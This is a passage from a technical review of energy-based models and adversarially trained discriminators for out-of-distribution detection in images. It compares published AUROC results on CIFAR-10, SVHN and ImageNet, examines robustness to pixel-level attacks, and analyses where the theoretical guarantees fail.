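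The paper reports that training with VERA was faster and more stable than training with Langevin-type samplers, and that VERA trained JEM much faster without loss of performance. It also reports that VERA worked on several kinds of data with no additional tuning. However, in 2021 Geng and colleagues could not reproduce VERA's published performance on images. After an extensive search for better settings, they still obtained an FID of 66.38 on CIFAR-10, compared with 34.55 for Maximum Entropy Generators on the same network architecture.

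### When the generator's reply is poor

The energy function is trained to raise the right-hand side of the bound, which equals the log-likelihood plus the gap. If the generator closes the gap before every energy function update, the update can increase this sum only by improving the likelihood. Otherwise, it can also increase the sum by widening the gap.

Suppose A, B and C have data probabilities 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and a faulty entropy estimate has left the generator stuck on A. Its entropy is zero, so the bound is

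E(A) − 0.7 E(A) − 0.3 E(B) = 0.3 (E(A) − E(B)).

With all three energies at zero, the bound is 0 and the true log-likelihood is −1.099. Setting E(A) to 10 and E(B) to −10 raises the bound to 6 but lowers the true log-likelihood to −14. The most common input, A, now has the highest energy and so looks the least familiar, and moving the two energies further apart would keep improving the objective. The bound does not constrain the energy of the outlier C, because neither the data nor the generator produces C.

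A generator that covers most of the model's distribution can cause a milder form of this problem. Suppose the energy is wrongly low in some region without data, and the region holds 1% of the model's probability. A generator that never samples from the region but otherwise matches the model has a gap of only −log 0.99, or about 0.01. Training therefore does little to push the generator into the region, so the energy there stays low and the detector would treat outliers there as in-distribution.

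Geng and colleagues demonstrated both halves of the problem on artificial data. They first fixed the energy at the true negative log-density and trained only the generator, which should have matched the data but collapsed onto part of the distribution. They then trained the energy function and the generator together with the usual objective, and the energy of the training data drifted towards minus infinity. Both experiments were small, but the first tested the generator fairly because the energy was exactly right.

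### Bounding the likelihood from both sides

As a remedy, Geng and colleagues proposed in 2021 to use different bounds on the loss, the negative log-likelihood, for the generator and the energy function. The generator still raises the usual objective, which is a lower bound, and this moves q towards the model's density. The energy function minimises an upper bound instead. The loss cannot exceed this upper bound, so the energy function can no longer improve its objective indefinitely while the likelihood gets worse.

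#### The generator's bound

The lower bound needs an entropy estimate that never exceeds the true entropy. A generator stretches or shrinks small regions of the noise space as it maps them to images, and its output is more spread out where it stretches more. The singular values of its Jacobian measure the stretching in each of d independent directions. Ignoring the added noise, the entropy is the entropy of z plus the average of the sum of their logarithms. Geng and colleagues replace every singular value with the smallest one, s₁:

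H(q) ≥ H(z) + average of d · log s₁.

For example, if a generator with two noise dimensions stretches one by a factor of 2 and the other by 0.5, the true sum is log 2 + log 0.5 = 0, while the bound is 2 log 0.5, or −1.386. Raising this bound increases the smallest stretch, which prevents the generator from ignoring any direction of the noise. The calculation needs no extra network, but it estimates s₁ iteratively, approaching it from above. Geng and colleagues stop early to save time, and acknowledge that the resulting overestimate can violate the bound.

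#### The energy function's bound

The loss equals the lower bound plus KL(q‖p), so an upper bound on the divergence gives an upper bound on the loss. In 2021, Geng and colleagues proved one that, in the form they use, is

KL(q‖p) ≤ M · (average over q of ‖∇ₓE(x) + ∇ₓ log q(x)‖²) + constant.

The model's log-density has gradient −∇ₓE, so the two terms inside the norm cancel wherever this matches the gradient of log q, the generator's log-density. The bound therefore penalises the energy function where the two gradients differ. GAN engineers had long used gradient penalties as a practical fix for instability, and this result provides a likelihood-based justification for a related penalty.

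The factor M depends on the volume that the generator's output covers. Geng and colleagues cannot compute this volume, so they tune M by hand. Without the correct M, the quantity that training minimises may not be an upper bound.

Their 2025 paper adds a second upper bound based on diffusion, which compares slopes after adding different amounts of noise to the images. This bound holds only if the energies at different noise levels satisfy an equation describing how noise spreads a density, but the network does not enforce it. The paper also adopts the mutual-information estimate as an alternative for the generator, although the estimate's Jensen–Shannon form is not a strict bound either. In practice, the method therefore uses approximations to bounds, and its value depends on the experimental results.

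In one of these experiments, Geng and colleagues measured the likelihood directly, training on handwritten digits with an energy function whose Z is known exactly. With the singular-value estimate, the average test log-likelihood was −2,167 when they used the R1-type penalty in place of an upper bound, −1,634 with the gradient-penalty bound and −1,561 with the diffusion bound. The −2,167 result had a standard deviation of 507, so the improvement from using a bound is uncertain. With the mutual-information estimate, the results in the same order were −1,819, −1,782 and −1,798, which is no clear improvement.

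### Detection with Maximum Entropy Generators

Kumar and colleagues first tested detection on KDD99, a set of network connection records used to study intrusion detection. They measured F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged records that are anomalies) and recall (the share of anomalies that the detector flags). Their model averaged 0.944 over five runs, compared with 0.740 for an earlier energy-based model and 0.937 for DAGMM, a system designed for anomaly detection. The lead over DAGMM is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.015.

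However, this test scored records by the squared slope of the energy, ‖∇ₓE(x)‖², not by the energy itself. Training penalises this slope on real data, so normal records should have low scores. But an outlier in a flat region of high energy would also have a low score and pass as normal. The result shows that the slope worked on these records, but it is weak evidence that the energy ranks familiar inputs below outliers.

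A second test used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Kumar and colleagues treated each of five digits in turn as the anomaly and the other nine digits as normal. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, for which chance level is the share of anomalies in the test set, not 0.5.

| Anomalous digit | Variational autoencoder | Maximum Entropy Generators | Bidirectional GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
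| 1 | 0.063 | 0.281 | 0.287 |
| 4 | 0.337 | 0.401 | 0.443 |
| 5 | 0.325 | 0.402 | 0.514 |
| 7 | 0.148 | 0.290 | 0.347 |
| 9 | 0.104 | 0.342 | 0.307 |

The energy-based model did better than the autoencoder on all five digits, but it did better than the bidirectional GAN, which trains an encoder alongside its generator, only on the 9. An unfamiliar digit is harder to detect than an unfamiliar kind of image because it has the same strokes and background as the training data.

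### VERA and a model that kept Langevin sampling

In *Improved Contrastive Divergence Training of Energy-Based Model*, Du, Li and colleagues (2021) compared VERA's detection results with those of other models trained on CIFAR-10. PixelCNN++ computes exact likelihoods, as Glow does. IGEBM is an earlier energy-based model trained with Langevin samples. The interpolations are blends of CIFAR-10 images. All values are AUROC.

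| Model | SVHN | Textures | CIFAR-10 interpolations | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Glow | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| IGEBM | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| JEM | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| VERA | 0.83 | Not given | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Du and colleagues | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.83 |

Against SVHN, all four energy-based models beat the two exact-likelihood models, which both score below chance. VERA also scores higher than JEM on all three outlier sets for which the table gives both scores. This is consistent with a learned generator finding contrastive samples that short Langevin runs miss, but the comparison does not isolate that cause. Du and colleagues mark JEM as not directly comparable because it trains on class labels. VERA's main use was to train JEM, so its scores may have benefited from labels too.

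The best model against SVHN, textures and CIFAR-100, by Du and colleagues, has no learned generator. It uses Langevin sampling and adds the entropy idea to it. They train the energy function with an extra signal that makes the sampler's output both low in energy and varied. They estimate variety from each sample's distance to its nearest neighbour among 100 earlier samples. Dai and colleagues had avoided this kind of estimate for photographs. Du and colleagues accept that it is inaccurate in high dimensions, but need it only to stop the samples from collapsing.

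The extra signal improved stability and image quality. Without it, training was unstable and FID on CIFAR-10 was 53.78. Lowering the samples' energy without rewarding variety gave stable training and an FID of 32.67, and adding the reward for variety brought it to 25.08. Du and colleagues did not repeat this comparison for AUROC. Their model also used altered copies of earlier samples as starting points and evaluated each image at three resolutions, so any of these changes could explain the score of 0.91. On interpolations, however, the model's AUROC was 0.65, well below VERA's 0.86.

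### Detection with bidirectional bounds

In 2021, Geng and colleagues trained several models themselves, using the same network architecture for all of them on each dataset. Their comparison includes a Wasserstein GAN, which is trained adversarially without the entropy term, with the R1-type penalty to limit the energy's slope. In 2025 they repeated the results and added the version with mutual information and the diffusion bound. In one column, the training data are cartoon faces and the outliers are photographs of bedrooms. All values are AUROC.

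| Model | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | Cartoon faces against bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein GAN, no entropy term | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Maximum Entropy Generators | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| VERA | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Singular-value entropy, R1-type penalty | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Singular-value entropy, gradient-penalty bound | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Mutual information, diffusion bound | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

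VERA's AUROC of 0.62 against SVHN is far below the 0.83 that Du and colleagues list. The difference could come from the networks, the use of labels or the trouble Geng and colleagues had tuning VERA. Knopov's retrained JEM, a Langevin-trained model, also fell short of the published result.

The two versions with singular-value entropy test the upper bound most directly, because Geng and colleagues changed only the energy function's penalty between them. The gradient-penalty bound raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.88 against SVHN, but lowered it from 0.64 to 0.53 against CIFAR-100 and from 0.67 to 0.53 against bedrooms. The diffusion version scored 0.84 against bedrooms but only 0.53 against SVHN. Choosing a model by its SVHN result would therefore give a detector barely better than chance at telling bedrooms from cartoon faces.

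The entropy term does not show a consistent advantage either. The Wasserstein GAN, whose exact solution allows the same energy for every input, scored higher against SVHN than every model except the one with the gradient-penalty bound. Something other than that solution must explain its score, such as the slope penalty, the network architecture or incomplete training. Geng and colleagues found the result surprising because this GAN does not estimate a density. They do not name an overall winner and advise caution in interpreting the scores, partly because the AUROC of energy-based models can vary widely during training.

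## How well do these detectors perform on ordinary and on altered outliers?

The AUROC scores of the generator-trained models come from ordinary outliers, which no attacker had altered. Binary adversarial training should also help with altered outliers, because PGD produces its contrastive samples much as an attacker would. Yin and colleagues tested this in 2020 and again in 2022 by measuring each detector on ordinary outliers and then on outliers that an attack had altered to look more like in-distribution data.

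### Four detectors on CIFAR-10

The 2022 paper compares four detectors with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data. Three of them are classifiers that use their confidence, the probability of the top class, as the familiarity score. Outlier Exposure trains its classifier to give every class the same probability on auxiliary outliers, which keeps confidence on them low. RATIO does this with auxiliary outliers that PGD has altered to raise the classifier's confidence, and it alters the in-distribution images too. It minimises

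(average over data of max L(x′, y)) + λ · (average over auxiliary outliers of max L(x′, u)),

where L is the classification loss, y is the correct label and u is a label that gives all classes equal probability. Each maximum runs over the images x′ within a set radius of the original. JEM, the third classifier, uses no auxiliary outliers, and its contrastive samples come from Langevin sampling that starts from noise.

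The fourth detector is the binary discriminator, whose score is its logit. Yin and colleagues describe it as a binary variant of RATIO because it needs no class labels. For this test they trained a separate model instead of using the one that generates images. PGD moved each auxiliary image a Euclidean distance of at most 0.5 and each CIFAR-10 image at most 0.25. These distances are short, so the limited-reach game describes this model better than Proposition 1 does.

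Yin and colleagues attacked the outliers with AutoAttack and left the CIFAR-10 test images unchanged. They took the attack radius, the number of outliers and the other methods' scores from the RATIO paper, but do not restate the radius or the number of outliers. Each cell below gives AUROC on unaltered outliers, then on attacked ones.

| Outliers | Outlier Exposure | JEM | RATIO | Binary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
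| SVHN | 0.994 → 0.006 | 0.893 → 0.073 | 0.965 → 0.813 | 0.930 → 0.816 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.914 → 0.027 | 0.876 → 0.192 | 0.916 → 0.730 | 0.883 → 0.703 |
| ImageNet | 0.898 → 0.015 | 0.867 → 0.212 | 0.913 → 0.735 | 0.897 → 0.712 |
| Uniform noise | 0.995 → 0.431 | 0.118 → 0.025 | 0.999 → 0.998 | 1.000 → 1.000 |

Outlier Exposure and RATIO use the same auxiliary dataset but perform very differently under attack. Diverse outliers alone therefore do not make a detector robust, and the difference must come mainly from altering the images during training.

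RATIO and the binary model perform similarly under attack. If each test used about 1,000 in-distribution and 1,000 out-of-distribution images, an AUROC near 0.73 would have a standard error of about 0.01, so the gaps of 0.027 and 0.023 are too small to rank the two methods with confidence. On unaltered images, RATIO leads by 0.016 to 0.035, except on noise, where both are almost perfect. Class labels may explain that lead, but the two models also come from different research groups and training runs.

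### Two scores from one JEM

JEM's scores on both SVHN and CIFAR-100 are higher in this table than the 0.67 in the earlier comparison. The earlier figures use log p(x), while these use confidence. Apart from a constant, log p(x) is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits, so it depends mostly on the size of the largest logit. Confidence depends only on the gaps between logits.

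Suppose a two-class model gives one image logits of 8 and 2, and another logits of 9 and 8.5. The first image has a confidence of 0.998 and a log-sum of 8.00. The second has a confidence of 0.622 but a log-sum of 9.47, so it ranks as more familiar under log p(x).

JEM's score of 0.893 against SVHN is therefore evidence about its classifier, but only weak evidence about its energy function. Its score of 0.118 on uniform noise is consistent with this. Langevin training raises the energy of noise-like images, but it can do so by lowering all the logits by the same amount. This doesn't change the differences between the logits, so the classifier stays as confident as before.

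### What robustness costs on unaltered outliers

The 2020 paper isolates the effect of the PGD search by comparing a binary model trained without it (K = 0) with one whose search takes up to five steps (K = 5). The test-time attack used 100 steps of PGD and could change each pixel value by at most 0.01, which amounts to a Euclidean distance of at most 0.55 on a CIFAR-10 image.

The table includes four rival classifiers. CCU adds a density estimator that limits confidence around uniform noise. GOOD computes a provable upper limit on confidence around each outlier and trains the network to keep that limit low. ACET trains on outliers altered by PGD, much as RATIO does. For unaltered outliers, Yin and colleagues list the best score that any paper reported, so a rival's scores on unaltered and altered outliers may come from different versions of the classifier.

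| Detector | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure | 0.988 → 0.037 | 0.953 → 0.110 |
| CCU | 0.971 → 0.148 | 0.930 → 0.233 |
| GOOD | 0.971 → 0.589 | 0.929 → 0.547 |
| ACET | 0.924 → 0.880 | 0.907 → 0.745 |
| Binary model, K = 0 | 0.996 → 0.010 | 0.941 → 0.071 |
| Binary model, K = 5 | 0.974 → 0.918 | 0.915 → 0.818 |

Without the search (K = 0), the binary model is as easy to fool as Outlier Exposure. Five search steps raise its AUROC under attack by 0.908 on SVHN and 0.747 on CIFAR-100, but lower its AUROC on unaltered outliers by 0.022 and 0.026. These losses are sizable relative to the model's original errors, since the share of pairs in which the outlier outranks the in-distribution image rises from 0.4% to 2.6% on SVHN and from 5.9% to 8.5% on CIFAR-100. AUROC also falls by 0.025 on resized TinyImageNet photographs and 0.006 on resized LSUN scenes. For a system that will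 never be attacked, K = 0 is the better detector on all of these datasets.

Stronger versions of the attack made little difference. On 1,000 in-distribution images and 1,000 outliers, Yin and colleagues tried five random restarts, larger steps and up to 1,000 steps. The K = 5 model's AUROC stayed between 0.914 and 0.916 on SVHN and between 0.823 and 0.827 on CIFAR-100. This suggests that 100 steps were enough for PGD to converge. However, all the variants used PGD, and a different kind of attack might have lowered AUROC further.

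With SVHN as the in-distribution data, the attack could change each pixel value by up to 0.03. A model with K = 45 scored an AUROC of 0.997 on altered CIFAR-10 images, compared with 0.995 for ACET, 0.984 for GOOD and 0.625 for Outlier Exposure. Several methods come close to a perfect score because house numbers are easy to tell from photographs of animals and vehicles.

The 2020 model with K = 5 did better than the 2022 model on unaltered outliers, scoring 0.974 against 0.930 on SVHN. The 2022 model was also trained on altered CIFAR-10 images, which may have lowered its accuracy somewhat, but the two papers also used different networks.

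### Tiny Images as the auxiliary dataset

Outlier Exposure, RATIO and both binary models took their auxiliary training images from 80 Million Tiny Images. This complicates the comparison, because CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are labelled subsets of that collection. An auxiliary image may therefore show a CIFAR-10 class, such as a cat or a truck, and training then teaches the detector to reject it. The unfiltered collection may even contain the CIFAR-10 images themselves.

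The overlap can also help, because auxiliary images from the same source have the same size and the same traces of shrinking as the in-distribution images, so the network has to separate the two sets by content. It also makes CIFAR-100 an easy test, since its images resemble the training outliers and may be among them. SVHN comes from a different source, so it is a fairer test of unfamiliar outliers. JEM trained without any auxiliary images, which explains part of its disadvantage.

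The creators of Tiny Images have withdrawn the dataset, so anyone repeating these experiments now has to use another auxiliary dataset, and that change alone can alter the scores.

### Larger images

Yin and colleagues also tested their models of faces, cats and churches at 256 by 256 pixels. The outliers included house numbers, CIFAR-10 photographs, ImageNet photographs, noise and images from the other two models' training sets. They altered the outliers with Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size as it runs, using 100 steps and five random restarts. The attack could move each outlier a Euclidean distance of up to 7. Each score comes from 1,024 in-distribution images and 1,024 outliers.

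Yin and colleagues report an AUROC of at least 0.993 for the face model and 0.981 for the cat model on every attacked set. The church model was weaker, scoring between 0.871 on altered CIFAR-10 photographs and 0.969 on altered faces. The attack lowered scores only slightly, with the largest drop, from 0.908 to 0.871, for the church model on CIFAR-10 photographs. According to the RATIO paper, an attack with a radius of 7 is enough to make an undefended detector such as Outlier Exposure fail completely.

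A distance of 7 is small, though, compared with the changes these models trained against. During training, the search could take 40 steps of length 2 for faces, 35 for churches and 25 for cats, so it could move an auxiliary image up to 80, 70 or 50 respectively. Spread evenly over a 256-by-256 colour image, a distance of 7 changes each value by only about 0.016, or 4/255. An attack with a radius of 100 does defeat the models.

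The outliers were also fairly easy to detect. A face looks very different from a house number or a church, and the ImageNet outliers come from the same collection as the auxiliary images. In three cases the face model's AUROC was slightly higher after the attack than before, for example 0.9988 instead of 0.9986 on ImageNet. A successful attack on the same images cannot raise the AUROC, so differences of about 0.001 here are probably noise.

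### A re-evaluation at 8/255

In 2022, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues argued in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* that many claims of robustness rested on weak tests. Some papers had let the attack change each pixel value by at most 1/255. Others had attacked the classifier's choice of class and then measured how well the detector still worked. OSAD, a defence that adds denoising layers to a classifier, had an AUROC of 0.813 when the attack targeted the predicted class of in-distribution images, but 0.544 when it targeted the detector's own score.

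Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked each detector's score directly with PGD, using changes of up to 8/255, about three times the 2020 limit on CIFAR-10. They trained the existing defences against changes of the same size. In separate tests, they altered in-distribution images to look unfamiliar, outliers to look familiar, or both. The table gives AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, averaged over eight outlier datasets. Their own detector is in the last row.

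| Detector | Unaltered | In-distribution images altered | Outliers altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, distance to class averages | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| OpenGAN on features | 0.971 | 0.473 | 0.425 | 0.266 |
| OSAD, recalibrated logits | 0.827 | 0.544 | 0.554 | 0.251 |
| ALOE, confidence | 0.843 | 0.664 | 0.538 | 0.287 |
| Robust classifier (HAT), recalibrated logits | 0.821 | 0.613 | 0.648 | 0.415 |
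| Adversarially Trained Discriminator | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

Their main table covers 26 combinations of existing model and score, and all 26 fall below 0.5, the chance level, when the attacker alters both ordinary inputs and outliers. This is a harder test than worst-case OOD detection, in which the attacker can alter only the outliers. In that easier test, 14 of the 26 fall below 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 23 on CIFAR-100. The claim that existing defences do worse than chance therefore depends partly on letting the attacker alter ordinary inputs as well.

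ATOM is a method that trains only against altered outliers. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, its AUROC is 0.728 when the outliers are altered but 0.089 when the in-distribution images are altered instead. The first figure matters if attackers would alter outliers to get forbidden images past a filter, and the second if they would alter in-distribution images to trigger false alarms.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues did not test RATIO or the binary models of Yin and colleagues. ALOE is the closest substitute for RATIO because it minimises the same objective, but it limits the change to each pixel value instead of the Euclidean distance. Its AUROC of 0.538 on altered outliers is much lower than RATIO's scores in the 2022 comparison. The two results don't contradict each other, because a change of 8/255 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image has a Euclidean length of 1.74, and the auxiliary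 outliers and test datasets were different too.

### The Adversarially Trained Discriminator

The detector that Azizmalayeri and colleagues propose builds on the full OpenGAN and works on features, not pixels. The features come from a classifier that had already learned to resist attacks through helper-based adversarial training (HAT), with its last layer removed. Training does not change this feature extractor, written h below. The generator G produces artificial features from noise z, and the objective is

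min over G, max over D of: (average over data of log min D(h(x′))) + α · (average over auxiliary outliers of log(1 − max D(h(x′)))) + (1 − α) · (average over z of log(1 − D(G(z)))).

The inner minimum and maximum run over images x′ within 8/255 of the original, and PGD approximates both. The weight α is 0.5. The discriminator thus has two kinds of adversary, PGD and the generator. The discriminator is fixed before PGD alters the real images, as in the discriminator-first game, but the generator follows the usual GAN formula.

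Azizmalayeri and colleagues used photographs of food as auxiliary outliers and SVHN to choose the best checkpoint. They attacked their own detector with 100 PGD steps and the others with only 10, so the comparison does not favour their detector on attack strength. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, its AUROC was 0.877 on unaltered images, 0.739 with altered outliers, and 0.553 with both the outliers and the in-distribution images altered. The last score is only slightly better than chance, but the best rival scored 0.363.

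In an ablation on CIFAR-10 with both inliers and outliers altered, the full detector's AUROC was 0.693. It fell to 0.511 when the discriminator was trained on unaltered images, to 0.560 when the detector worked on pixels with no feature extractor, and to 0.029 when the features came from an ordinary classifier. An attacker can apparently change an ordinary classifier's features so much that training the discriminator on altered images no longer helps.

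The generator's contribution is less clear because the ablation has no version without it. Azizmalayeri and colleagues argue that PGD need not alter the generated samples, which are already adversarial because the generator tries to fool the discriminator. In the pixel version, also altering the generated images lowered AUROC slightly, from 0.560 to 0.546. This supports leaving them unaltered but does not show that the detector needs them.

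### Adversarial outlier exposure in 2025

Adversarial changes to the training outliers can also improve detection when there is no attacker. In 2025, Botschen, Kirchheim and Ortmeier, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure*, combined Outlier Exposure with a single attack step on a classifier's energy:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇xE(x)).

Every input value changes by ε in the direction that lowers the energy, which makes the outlier look more familiar. The classifier then learns to give all classes equal probability on the altered outlier x′. The outliers were about 10,000 images from a GAN trained only on the in-distribution data, with its noise input set to produce unusual images, so no dataset such as Tiny Images was needed.

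Botschen and colleagues fine-tuned existing classifiers for ten epochs and tested them on eight outlier datasets. The table gives the averages for the energy score.

| Outliers in training | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 AUROC | CIFAR-100 FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.869 | 43.7% | 0.818 | 47.5% |
| Unaltered | 0.938 | 28.9% | 0.844 | 42.4% |
| With random noise | 0.966 | 16.3% | 0.911 | 31.2% |
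| With the energy step | 0.968 | 16.0% | 0.937 | 24.7% |

On CIFAR-10, random noise accounted for almost all of the improvement over unaltered outliers. The energy step helped more clearly on CIFAR-100, where it raised AUROC by 0.026 over the noise version. Classification accuracy fell only from 94.6% to 94.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.5% to 74.8% on CIFAR-100. A much older score, which measures distances between features and uses no training outliers, reached 0.956 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.868 on CIFAR-100.

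In the 2020 ablation, altering the auxiliary images made detection of unaltered outliers slightly worse, but here it improved detection. The training outliers may explain the difference. Ten thousand images from one GAN are much less varied than Tiny Images, so altering them adds variety that Tiny Images already has. The strong result for random noise fits this explanation.

The evidence for robustness is weaker. In tests by Botschen and colleagues, the fine-tuned models stayed well above chance under attack, while ordinary Outlier Exposure deteriorated quickly. But the attack took a single step and aimed to raise the classifier's confidence, although the detector used the energy. Azizmalayeri and colleagues had shown that attacking a quantity the detector doesn't use can give misleading results. A network can also learn to resist one large step and still fail against many small ones. Botschen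 and colleagues tried PGD during training and found that the single step consistently gave better results, but they do not report a PGD attack on the finished detector.

### The training recipe and the choice of score

Several of these detectors start from an adversarially trained classifier. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) examined how such training affects the detection of unaltered outliers. They paired 56 ImageNet classifiers, all ResNet-50s trained with different recipes, with each of 21 detection scores, including energy, and tested them on eight outlier datasets. None of the classifiers were trained specifically for OOD detection.

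The standard ResNet-50 classifies 76.19% of ImageNet test images correctly. Among networks below that level, AUROC tended to rise with accuracy (rank correlation 0.38). Above it, AUROC fell slightly as accuracy rose. Most of the networks in the lower range had been adversarially trained, which reduces accuracy and shrinks the gaps between logits. Low accuracy hurt confidence-based scores most and scores based on feature distances less.

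Part of the reason is that confidence tends to be lower on images the classifier gets wrong. Confidence separated correctly classified in-distribution images from outliers with an AUROC of 0.907, but only 0.677 for misclassified ones. GRAM, a score based on statistics from many layers of the network, had an AUROC of 0.897 in both cases. An adversarially trained classifier makes more mistakes, so a detector that relies on its confidence will flag more ordinary images as outliers.

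The ResNet-50 versions of Dual Adversarial Training were also far less accurate than the standard network. The pattern is a reason to check how well they detect unaltered outliers, but it may not hold for them, since their energy function is also trained on outliers.

Krumpl and colleagues attribute 21% of the variation in AUROC to the pairing of network and score, more than to the network or the score alone. The kind of outlier accounts for another 34%. A detector's result on one network therefore doesn't reliably predict its result on another. This caution also applies to the comparisons on CIFAR-10, where each method usually appears with a single network.

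### A large energy-based model without auxiliary outliers

Lee, Gladstone and Du (2026), in *Scaling Transformer Energy-Based Models for High Quality Image Synthesis*, trained a transformer to assign energies to compressed codes of ImageNet images. They generated contrastive samples from the model itself by Langevin sampling, starting from Gaussian noise or earlier samples. They used no auxiliary outliers or separate generator network, but they did use features from a pretrained vision model to guide the transformer's internal features on real images.

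Lee and colleagues used the energy directly as the detection score and compared it with three diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Diffusion models do not compute an energy, so they needed an additional scoring procedure. The in-distribution images were the ImageNet validation set, and the outliers were unaltered. All values are AUROC.

| Outliers | Energy-based model | SiT with feature guidance | SiT | DiT |
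|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 0.904 | 0.780 | 0.733 | 0.777 |
| Textures | 0.687 | 0.438 | 0.426 | 0.439 |
| SUN (scenes) | 0.640 | 0.500 | 0.513 | 0.505 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.636 | 0.481 | 0.621 | 0.669 |
| Average | 0.717 | 0.549 | 0.573 | 0.598 |

The energy-based model had the best average and scored below another model only on Places365, where DiT did better. Guidance from a pretrained vision model does not seem to explain the lead, because the diffusion model with similar guidance had the lowest average. Still, an average of 0.717 is modest for ImageNet. In the study by Krumpl and colleagues, a score based on the nearest training features had an overall AUROC of 0.879, though on a partly different set of outliers. Diffusion models are weak baselines for a detector, and the comparison includes no method designed for out-of-distribution detection.

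Lee and colleagues describe the energy as a score based on density, but their loss makes this only approximate. Its main part is

(average of E over data) − (average of E over samples) + λ · (average of E² over data + average of E² over samples).

The squared terms stop the energies from drifting. If the data have density p(x) and the sampler's output is fixed with density q(x), setting the derivative at each point to zero gives

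E(x) = (q(x) − p(x)) / (2λ(p(x) + q(x))).

The energy depends only on the ratio between the data and sampler densities, as a discriminator's output does. If the sampler matched the data exactly, the energy would be 0 on all of the data. With a small λ, even a slight mismatch can produce large differences in energy, so the ranking can still follow density fairly closely.

The comparison leaves out energy-based models trained with PGD samples, so it does not show whether Langevin samples or adversarially altered outliers produce a better detector for ImageNet.

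## Where do the theoretical guarantees fail in practice?

At the exact optimum of the discriminator-first game, the discriminator D scores no outlier above 1/2, even after an attack. A trained network has this property only if training removes every false peak (a local maximum of D away from the data). Training looks for these peaks with a gradient search that starts from a limited set of images and stops after a limited number of steps, so it can miss some.

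### The claim that every false peak disappears

Yin and colleagues (2020) claimed in Proposition 2 that training removes every false peak if D has enough capacity and the auxiliary data have positive density everywhere outside the support of the real data.

The proof does not rule out updates that lower a peak by ever smaller amounts. Suppose a peak has height 0.9, its surroundings are at 0.4, and successive updates lower the peak by 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and so on. The drops never add up to more than 0.4, so the peak always stays above its surroundings. A valid proof would need a minimum size for each drop. The size of a drop depends on how many samples reach the peak, and fewer can reach it if it narrows as it falls.

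The proof also assumes that around each peak the gradient is zero only at the peak itself, but a network can be flat over a whole region. This gap is probably harmless where auxiliary data cover the plateau, because samples that start there do not move and the update lowers D there. The same mechanism can also move training away from the constant discriminator, which is optimal under Proposition 1 but detects nothing. If D is 1/2 everywhere, the search cannot move the auxiliary samples, so the next update begins to separate them from the data.

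The density condition is a bigger problem in practice. Positive density means that a sample will eventually land near every peak, but this could take far longer than any training run. In 2022, Yin and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 image model for 172,000 updates with batches of 32, or about 5.5 million auxiliary images. Splitting the range of each of an image's 3,072 values in half gives more than 10^924 cells. Almost none of these cells ever contain a starting point, so D's values there depend on how the network generalises.

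In the 2022 paper, Yin and colleagues write only that repeated searches and updates suppress the local maxima, and they support this with a simulation. They do not state Proposition 2 there.

### Starting points in two dimensions

In their 2020 simulation, Yin and colleagues tried several initialisations of D with each of two arrangements of auxiliary points. The false peaks disappeared when the points were spread evenly over the square, but some remained when the points were bunched in one corner.

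The surviving peaks were tiny, with plotted values of D ranging only from about 0.498 to 0.500, although the paper describes some values away from the data as above 1/2. But AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so an outlier that scores even slightly higher than the data still ranks above it.

A plot of the gradient of D shows why the peaks survived. Every path from the corner led to the data, so no sample came near the remaining peaks. These peaks would not have been visible in the training loss, because the loss equals its theoretical value for a perfect solution when all the contrastive samples reach the data and D is about 1/2 there.

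The 2022 simulation gave the same result. Yin and colleagues point out that PGD adds no noise, so a sample's starting point determines where it ends up. Variety in the contrastive samples therefore has to come from variety in the auxiliary data. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with three auxiliary datasets: one class of CIFAR-100, all of CIFAR-100, and 80 Million Tiny Images. Tiny Images, the most varied, gave the best FID. But it is also by far the largest, and FID measures the quality of generated images, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about false peaks.

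### Uniform noise in image space

The simulations suggest that uniform noise would be ideal auxiliary data, because its samples can fall anywhere in the input space. Yin and colleagues tested this in 2020 with one CIFAR-10 class as the in-distribution data. They trained one model with no search steps (K = 0) and one with 15 (K = 15). Each cell below gives AUROC on unaltered outliers, then on outliers moved by an attack over a distance of up to 1.

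| Outliers | K = 0 | K = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 1.000 → 1.000 | 1.000 → 1.000 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.000 → 1.000 | 1.000 → 1.000 |
| ImageNet | 0.586 → 0.516 | 0.577 → 0.506 |
| Bedrooms | 0.579 → 0.503 | 0.576 → 0.498 |
| SVHN | 0.580 → 0.514 | 0.571 → 0.504 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.550 → 0.482 | 0.544 → 0.474 |
| Faces | 0.524 → 0.451 | 0.514 → 0.441 |

Both models recognise noise perfectly but are barely better than chance on real images. The search did not help, since the K = 15 model scores slightly lower on all five image sets. The paper's overall averages of 0.688 and 0.683 include the two noise sets, and without them the averages on unaltered outliers are 0.564 and 0.556.

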